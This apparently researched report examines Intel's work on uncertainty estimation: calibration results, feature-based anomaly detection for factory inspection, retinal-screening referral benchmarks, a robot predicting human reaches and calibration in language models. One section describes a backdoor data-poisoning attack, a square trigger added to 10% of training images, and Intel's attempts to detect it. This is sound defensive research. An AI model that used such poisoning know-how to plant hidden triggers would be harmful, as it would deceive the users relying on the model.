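The researchers tested the networks on clean images and on 80 altered versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The main measure was expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. The table also shows the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which improves when predictions are more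 informative as well as when they are better calibrated. Lower scores are better on both measures. The figures are averages over the 16 kinds of damage at full strength.

| Method | ImageNet calibration error | ImageNet Brier score | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-10 Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 19.4% | 0.964 | 31.5% | 0.785 |
| Temperature scaling | 16.0% | 0.945 | 19.9% | 0.697 |
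| Monte Carlo dropout | 15.3% | 0.961 | 24.1% | 0.728 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.8% | 0.888 | 16.1% | 0.639 |
| Bayesian network | 11.9% | 0.922 | 23.9% | 0.702 |
| Bayesian network with Intel's loss | 5.4% | 0.900 | 13.7% | 0.646 |

Intel's loss function roughly halved the Bayesian network's calibration error, bringing it below the ensemble's. The ensemble had better Brier scores on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10, it also did better on negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Based on these figures, Intel's method is the better choice for a user who needs the stated percentages to be right, while the ensemble gives slightly better predictions overall.

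An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and storage of a single network but only five passes per image, whereas the Bayesian networks in this comparison used 128.

Temperature scaling requires the least computation of the remedies in the table. It divides the network's raw scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to percentages. Krishnan and Tickoo also used their loss to choose this constant. For an ordinary network on clean CIFAR-10 images, that reduced the calibration error from 4.6% to 2.1% without a Bayesian network. At the strongest level of image damage, it helped much less, reducing the error from 31.5% to 27.7%. Training the ordinary network with their loss reduced the error at that level to 23.2%.

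The loss also helped to detect unfamiliar images. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. When the CIFAR-10 networks were tested on images of house numbers, the Bayesian network with Intel's loss had an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary network and 95.8% for the ensemble.

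### Deep-feature modelling

Many companies already have a working network and do not want to train a new one. Deep-feature modelling leaves its weights alone and examines its features, the numbers that its inner layers compute for each image. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, proceeded as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features at a chosen layer.
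2. Compress them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. Keeping 99.5% of the variation removed up to 90% of the dimensions.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the compressed features of each category.
4. For a new image, calculate how likely its features are under these distributions. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image.

Ahuja and colleagues modeled the features of each category with its own bell curve, or a mixture of several. An earlier method had assumed that the features of every category are spread out in the same way. The newer method takes one ordinary pass through the network plus a short calculation.

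The change sometimes made a large difference. For one CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, AUROC at an inner layer rose from 51%, barely better than chance, to 78%. But for another network shown pictures of rooms and buildings, it fell from 84% to 83% with separate curves and to 75% with mixtures. The method also detected adversarial images and videos.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) added an alternative score that needs no probability distribution. It compresses a new image's features, reconstructs them and measures the error, which is the distance between the original and reconstructed features. Suppose each image has only two features, and the two are always equal in the training images, so all the points lie on a diagonal line. An image at (2, 2) is unchanged by compression to that line and has an error of 0. An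 image at (3, 1) is reconstructed as (2, 2), an error of 1.41. The score's weakness is that an image at (100, 100) also has an error of 0, although it is far from all the training images and a fitted probability distribution would detect it.

Intel applied the reconstruction error to factory inspection, where defects are rare and nobody can list them all in advance. In *FRE*, Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) fitted the compression only to images of flawless products, using networks that had already learned general features from other photographs. The size of the error shows whether a product is defective, and a map of the errors across the image shows where the defect is.

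Intel tested its method mainly on the MVTec AD dataset. According to Intel's *State-of-the-Art Visual Quality Inspection*, the dataset has more than 5,000 photographs of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, such as bottles and tiles, with deliberately added cuts, scratches and dirt. Intel's method had an average AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.9% for PaDiM and 99.1% for PatchCore, a more complex method that stores a large bank of features. On a separate set of magnetic tiles, Intel's method scored 99.2% and PatchCore scored 97.9%. Intel's method also located defects about as well as PatchCore.

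The reconstruction error is a distance rather than a probability, so a factory has to choose the threshold for rejecting a part. A high AUROC does not determine that threshold.

### The claim of 300 frames per second

Intel states that its anomaly detection algorithm ran at "well over 300 fps" on a single Xeon-class processor. Ndiour and colleagues reported lower speeds in the 2022 paper, measured on a Xeon Platinum 8280 without a graphics processor. These speeds depend heavily on the network that supplies the features.

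| Network | Frames per second | AUROC on MVTec AD | Time to fit the compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 251.5 | 94.1% | 5.8 seconds |
| VGG16 | 133.1 | 91.1% | 8.8 seconds |
| ResNet50 | 89.2 | 94.2% | 11.3 seconds |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 61.5 | 98.4% | 7.4 seconds |

The figure of 300 may come from later measurements. The conference poster by Ndiour and colleagues compares speeds on different computing platforms, and a newer Xeon could plausibly run ResNet18 at more than 300 frames per second. The most accurate configuration, which reached 98.4%, was not the fastest and ran at 61.5 frames per second. Industrial cameras typically record 30 frames per second, so one processor could serve two cameras with the accurate version or eight with the fast one.

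Competing methods have also become fast. *EfficientAD* (Batzner, 2024) presents a network that computes its features in less than a millisecond. ResNet18, at 251.5 frames per second, takes about 4 milliseconds per image, but that includes loading and resizing the image, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Bayesian-Torch, Anomalib and Geti

Intel released Bayesian-Torch, an open-source library that lets developers replace the layers of a standard network with Bayesian ones. The library includes code for the sampling and the penalty term, but the repeated passes still require extra computation.

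Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which can reduce the memory and computation a network needs. It is a particular problem for Bayesian neural networks because rounding can remove the spread of their weights. Suppose a weight has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.002, and the hardware rounds each draw to the nearest 0.01. About 99% of the draws then become exactly 0.05, and the passes hardly differ. The prediction may stay as accurate as before while the uncertainty estimate becomes worthless. Intel's researchers wrote a paper on how quantisation affects the quality of uncertainty estimates.

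Deep-feature modelling reached users through Anomalib, Intel's open-source library of anomaly detection methods. *Anomalib* (2022) describes the library's purpose as collecting recent methods so that people can compare and use them. Ahuja and Utku Genc, who worked on the factory method, co-wrote the paper.

Anomalib is still under development, with four detection models added in version 2.5.0, and researchers continue to use Intel's method through it. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (September 2026) combined Anomalib's version of Intel's method with DINOv3, a newer image network. Suppressing features that distracted the detector raised its AUROC by 2 points across five product categories. Intel Labs' separately published code, *Anomaly Detection using Feature Reconstruction Error from Deep Features*, has only 14 recorded changes and looks more like a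 supplement to the research paper than a maintained product. It is unclear whether Intel was still maintaining Bayesian-Torch in 2026.

*Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) uses the reconstruction error to check whether a car's display draws its warning lights correctly. If the error exceeds a threshold, the system can trigger a countermeasure. Intel promotes ARCeye, a partner's inspection system that runs Anomalib on Intel processors without a separate graphics card. But Anomalib contains many methods, so ARCeye does not necessarily use the one from Tickoo's team.

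The link to Geti, Intel's platform for building AI models, is looser. Intel reports that its active-learning algorithms "are influencing" Geti. Active learning uses a model's uncertainty to choose which images people should label next, on the assumption that the model learns more from difficult images than from easy ones. Intel gives no figure for the labelling work saved, and its wording doesn't make clear how much of the research is in the product. Geti's maintenance status in 2026 is also unclear.

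### Simpler rivals and newer tests

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software package, *probly*, to compare many uncertainty methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the network that Krishnan and Tickoo had used. One task was selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when its uncertainty is high. An ordinary single network did very well at this, and only some of the more elaborate methods beat it. Deep ensembles and several other methods were clearly better than the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images.

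The extra computation that a Bayesian network or an ensemble needs is therefore hard to justify if a company only wants to send doubtful cases to a person. It is easier to justify where inputs may differ greatly from the training data, though deep-feature modelling addresses the same problem with far less computation.

Conformal prediction is another method that needs little computation. It works on top of any classifier and returns a set of answers, such as "obstacle or shadow", that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for example 90%. In the method's standard form, this guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the data used to set the method up, so it can fail on the unfamiliar inputs that worried Intel.

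Hofman and colleagues find that the practical use of uncertainty methods remains limited. They attribute this to scattered code, undocumented settings and tests that differ between papers. Libraries such as Bayesian-Torch and Anomalib make the methods easier to try, but developers still have to find out which method works for their task.

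## Whether uncertainty estimates made AI systems more reliable

A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate helps prevent accidents only if a person or machine acts on it. For example, a clinic can send doubtful scans to a doctor, and a robot can wait until it is clearer what a nearby person is doing. Intel's case for measuring uncertainty depends on whether such responses make the whole system safer or more useful.

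### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 medical scans and gets 900 right. A doctor has time to check 200 of them, so the clinic sends the doctor the 200 with the highest uncertainty. The benefit of the uncertainty estimates depends on how many of the 100 mistakes are among those 200.

| Mistakes among the 200 referred scans | Mistakes among the other 800 | Accuracy on the other 800 |
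|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 95% |
| 20 | 80 | 90% |
| 5 | 95 | 88% |

In the middle row, the uncertainty is unrelated to the mistakes, so the clinic would have done just as well picking scans at random. In the bottom row, the model is confident when it is wrong, so the doctor spends the day on scans that it mostly classified correctly, and the error rate among the remaining scans is higher than it was across all of them.

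If the model's error rate is $e$, the clinic refers a share $r$ of the scans, and these contain a share $c$ of the mistakes, the accuracy on the rest is

$$1 - \frac{e\,(1-c)}{1-r}.$$

Referral therefore raises accuracy only if $c$ is larger than $r$. Whether it is depends on the order of the uncertainty scores, not their size, so even a badly calibrated model can do well. Calibration matters if the clinic instead refers every scan below a fixed confidence, such as 95%.

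### The diabetic retinopathy benchmark

Researchers at Oxford built a test around this procedure using diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Specialists grade photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage), and the model has to predict whether the grade is 2 or higher, the level at which a patient should see an eye doctor.

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network that were about equally accurate on the full set of retinal photographs, at 84% to 85%. When the most uncertain half of the photographs were referred, accuracy on the rest was 86.1% for an ordinary network, 88.1% for a Bayesian network and 89.9% for a deep ensemble. An ensemble of networks with Monte Carlo dropout was the most accurate, at 92.4%.

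The networks were also tested on photographs from India, taken of a different population with different cameras. The ordinary network's uncertainty estimates barely helped there. Referring the half of the photographs it was least certain about raised its accuracy only from 76.5% to 77.5%, while the same procedure raised the dropout ensemble's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%.

Earlier rankings had put Bayesian networks ahead of Monte Carlo dropout, but they were based on small datasets with 4 to 16 numbers per example. Each of these photographs has nearly 800,000. Filos and colleagues argue that the small tests steered researchers towards the wrong methods.

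*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to a larger network and twelve methods, half of them ensembles of three networks. The team trained the models on 35,126 photographs from the United States and tested them on 42,670 others from the same source and 2,929 from India. The table shows the AUROC for some of the methods, which measures how reliably they rank photographs with the disease above those without it. The after-referral figures cover only the 30% of photographs that the model kept.

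| Method | US, no referral | US, 70% referred | India, no referral | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 55.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 67.4% |
| Dropout ensemble | 92.5% | 97.7% | 94.1% | 62.3% |
| Bayesian network | 83.3% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Ensemble of Bayesian networks | 85.4% | 89.2% | 93.2% | 94.2% |

Without referral, every method scored better on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Nearly all of them met the British health service's standard for automated diagnosis on the Indian photographs, while only the dropout methods had met it on the American ones. But when the models kept only the cases they were most confident about and referred the rest, most of them did far worse, and the ordinary network was close to guessing. A hospital that checked only the results without referral would miss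 this and conclude that the system was safe to use.

The ranking also changed with the source of the photographs. With 70% referral, the ensemble of Bayesian networks ranked second to last of the twelve methods on American photographs and first on Indian ones. The dropout ensemble fell from first to tenth.

On the Indian photographs, the deep ensemble's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.4% when it referred half of them, whereas random referral would have left it unchanged. Band and colleagues describe most methods' uncertainty estimates on these photographs as no better than random referral, which is a bit too harsh for some of them. The results look worse when measured by AUROC, because a diseased patient whom the model confidently calls healthy ranks below almost everyone who really is healthy, so a few such mistakes among the remaining cases lower the score a lot. These mistakes also matter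 most in screening, since no doctor will see them.

Results were better in another test, in which the networks trained only on photographs with grades 0 to 2 and then had to recognise grades 3 and 4. Accuracy, here the share of severe cases detected, rose steadily with the referral rate. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% at a referral rate of about 50%, while the ordinary network got there at a rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. But the other variational methods, including the standard Bayesian network, did worse than the ordinary network.

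These results make it hard to choose a method. In 2019 the Bayesian network did worse than dropout and ensembles on the Indian photographs, but in the later benchmark it did much better than either. Both tests covered the same disease and used the same two collections of photographs, but the network and the preparation of the images had changed.

Results also depend on who runs the comparison. *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a variant that draws weights closer to their averages. According to a note added later, the method did worse in a newer benchmark than in the original tests. In Band and colleagues' results, it was right on 74.2% of the American photographs, while a program that always answered "no disease" would have been right on 80.8%. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), the method's creator considers several explanations,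 including that wanting the method to win may have subtly influenced the original experiments.

### Intel's part in the benchmarks

The Intel Probabilistic Computing Center probably supported the 2019 benchmark, although no document states this outright. Intel had assigned benchmarks for Bayesian networks to Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Real World Benchmarks for Deep Probabilistic AI* describes a project to develop such benchmarks with Intel Labs on Intel servers, which began in September 2018, four months after Intel's announcement. The Oxford research group OATML maintained the code page, *bdl benchmarks*, which credits its sponsors by logo. Intel's logo is one of the project's four image files. The 2019 paper has no funding statement.

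Intel's role in the later benchmark was smaller. Band and colleagues thank Intel Labs for computing support and Google Research for computing and storage. The Rhodes Trust funded the two lead authors, one of whom also had funding from Qualcomm and a British research council. Ranganath Krishnan of Intel Labs advised on variational inference and adapted a training script for one of the methods. This method was a Bayesian neural network in which only a small part of each layer's weights is random. An ensemble of these networks was among the three best methods on Indian photographs when 70% of them were referred.

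### Can anyone trust uncertainty on new data?

The Indian results illustrate the main objection to this line of research. Developers tune and check uncertainty estimates on data they have, but users need the estimates most on data that nobody has collected yet. A network's prediction for a new kind of image can be wrong, and so can its estimate of how unfamiliar the image is.

One response is to collect some of the new data. Band and colleagues set aside 733 of the Indian photographs for developers to tune their models on, and compared this with tuning on American photographs alone. A hospital could similarly have its own doctors grade a few hundred scans before it relies on a model. With 300 scans and a true accuracy of 90%, the typical error of the estimate is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. The hospital should choose the scans at random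 from those on which the model is confident, since no doctor would otherwise see them. This check does not help if the data change again later.

Another reply is that the field needs better measures. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, listed in OATML's *Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues in its abstract that the usual division into data uncertainty and model uncertainty is too crude for everything researchers want from it, and that popular measures based on entropy can be poor estimators. Intel's researchers used a measure of this kind to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

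Neither reply is a guarantee, and a general guarantee is impossible because any method has to assume something about how new data relate to old data, and that assumption can be wrong. The benchmark does show that some methods fail much less badly than others under a particular change, and that developers can find this out before the methods are used on patients.

### A robot that anticipates a person's reach

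Intel's own researchers tested the use of uncertainty in a robot that packs boxes with a person. In *Intuitive & Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman (2022) put 16 coloured cubes on a table between a person and a robot arm, with one box for both to fill. The robot had to infer which cube the person was reaching for so that it could start on another.

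The method is called approximate Bayesian computation, and it replaces a formula for the probabilities with a simulator:

1. Choose a possible target on the table. Targets near the person, near the point the person is looking at or on top of a cube are more likely from the start.
2. Simulate how a human hand would move to that target.
3. Compare the simulated path with what the cameras have recorded so far.
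4. Keep the target if the two paths are close, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat this for many targets. Those that remain show where the person is probably reaching.

A strict tolerance in step 4 gives a better approximation than a loose one, but it is slower because it discards most of the simulations.

The robot starts moving once it is certain enough that its own cube is out of the person's way, even if it hasn't identified exactly which cube the person wants. If it has a choice, it takes the cube farthest from any the person might still want. This is a sensible use of uncertainty because the robot avoids every cube that remains likely.

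Felip and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, under which the robot starts reaching when the person's hand begins to leave the box. They ran the task ten times with each method.

| Average | Simple rule | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 40.7 ± 6.7 s | 36.5 ± 2.8 s |
| Robot's head start before the person has finished | 0.85 s | 2.91 s |
| Person's idle time | 2.02 s | 0.97 s |
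| Robot's idle time | 1.09 s | 0.62 s |

A person working alone needed 57 seconds, so most of the time saved came from having a robot, and prediction cut the time by a further 10%. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a gap as large as 4.2 seconds would occur about 9% of the time even if prediction made no difference. The reduction in the person's idle time is much clearer.

Felip and colleagues do not state how many people took part, so one person could have done all the runs. They conclude that anticipation did not compromise safety, but they measured only times and did not report counts of collisions or near misses. The experiment supports predicting what people will do, but it can't separate the benefit of representing uncertainty from the benefit of predicting at all, because no version of the robot acted on a single best guess.

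Simulating one reach took about 150 milliseconds, so checking all 9,100 squares of a grid on the table would have taken almost 23 minutes. The researchers trained a small neural network on 10,000 simulated reaches to imitate the simulator, with an average error of 1.7 centimetres. The network processed the whole grid in 10 milliseconds, and once the program had stored the paths, each update took 1 millisecond.

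The speed-up here was more than 100,000-fold over the original simulator running on a single processor thread, and most of it came from replacing the simulator rather than from better hardware. Intel's claim of a 200-fold speed-up for Bayesian inference does not come from this work. Intel cites no paper for that figure, so its baseline is unknown.

Jean-Bernard Hayet of CIMAT, the center's member for human intent estimation, works on predicting where people will walk. A pedestrian approaching a lamp post may pass it on the left or the right, and a program that averages the two paths predicts a collision with the post. *SocialVAE*, by Xu, Hayet and Karamouzas, describes a system that takes account of other people nearby and makes a random draw at each time step, so repeated runs give different plausible paths. The project page *Trajectory and intention forecasting* lists three CIMAT master's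 theses on the subject between 2020 and 2023. It is unclear whether Intel paid for any of this work.

Other groups are still working on calibrating such forecasts. *DD-MDN* (Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts human movement and calibrates its own uncertainty.

### Detecting poisoned training data

Security was one of the gains Intel had expected in 2018. In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues studied an attack that adds images with a small pattern and a wrong label to the training data. The trained network works normally except on images with the pattern. In one test, 10% of the training images carried a small square. The network still classified 88% of clean images correctly but gave the attacker's label to 84% of images with the square.

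The Intel team tried to detect such images at inference time with two of its existing methods. Deep-feature modelling compared each image's features with those of clean images the team had set aside, while the Bayesian network used its own model uncertainty. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Share of poisoned images | Deep features, AUROC | Bayesian network, AUROC | Bayesian network, precision-recall score |
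|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | 58.6% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 55.2% | 82.0% |
| 30% | 95.6% | 53.0% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 95.8% | 50.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 92.0% | 50.1% | 49.2% |

Deep-feature modelling worked well and was almost perfect on handwritten digits. The Bayesian network failed because it had been trained on the poisoned images, so the attacker's pattern did not raise its uncertainty.

Subedar and colleagues judge the Bayesian network more favorably, concluding from the precision-recall score that it does well when few images are poisoned. That score depends on the mix of clean and poisoned images in the test. The scores in the last column are close to the shares of clean images (90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%), which is about what guessing would produce if the test sets had that mix. The AUROC does not depend on the mix, and it shows little detection on CIFAR-10 at any level of poisoning.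 On handwritten digits, the Bayesian network had some success at the lowest level, with an AUROC of 83%.

Deep-feature modelling needs a set of images that the defender knows to be clean. Companies that buy a trained model can often collect such a set. The tests did not include attackers who know about the detector and design the pattern to avoid it, or attackers who poison less than 10% of the data.

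### How people read uncertainty

The discussion so far has assumed that people respond sensibly to warnings. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021), which Intel lists among its publications and which has co-authors from Intel Labs, warns that people often misread uncertainty. It still argues that developers should report a model's uncertainty as well as explanations of its answers, because an explanation alone may not reveal that the model lacks the knowledge for the task.

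Even perfectly calibrated percentages can lead to bad decisions. A driver may treat a 15% chance of a child in the road as "no child", although it is ample reason to brake. A doctor who sees "90% healthy" on screen after screen may stop looking closely, even though one in ten of those patients has the disease. A rule for when to refer a patient avoids part of the problem because it turns the number into an action, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

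### Language models

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy with large image and language datasets and neglects other concerns, including uncertainty. Rudner, who helped lead the retina benchmark, is a co-author.

Uncertainty is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier with ten categories. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 50% to "Canberra" and 45% to "The capital is Canberra". It looks undecided, although both answers are the same. Another model might give 95% to "Sydney", because the percentages measure how likely text is to come next, and a common mistake can be very likely.

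In *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024) applied the idea behind Intel's accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss for images to language models. During fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, their loss rewards low uncertainty where the model predicts the right word and high uncertainty where it predicts a wrong one. They report better calibration than with standard fine-tuning, and better detection of false answers and of questions outside the training subject.

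The weak point of this loss is how it defines a correct prediction. In image classification, a label is either correct or not, but in text, a prediction counts as wrong if it differs from the training example, even if it is a good synonym. Training with this loss therefore partly makes the model uncertain about wording. This matters little for short factual answers, but in a long answer most of the words could be different without changing any fact.
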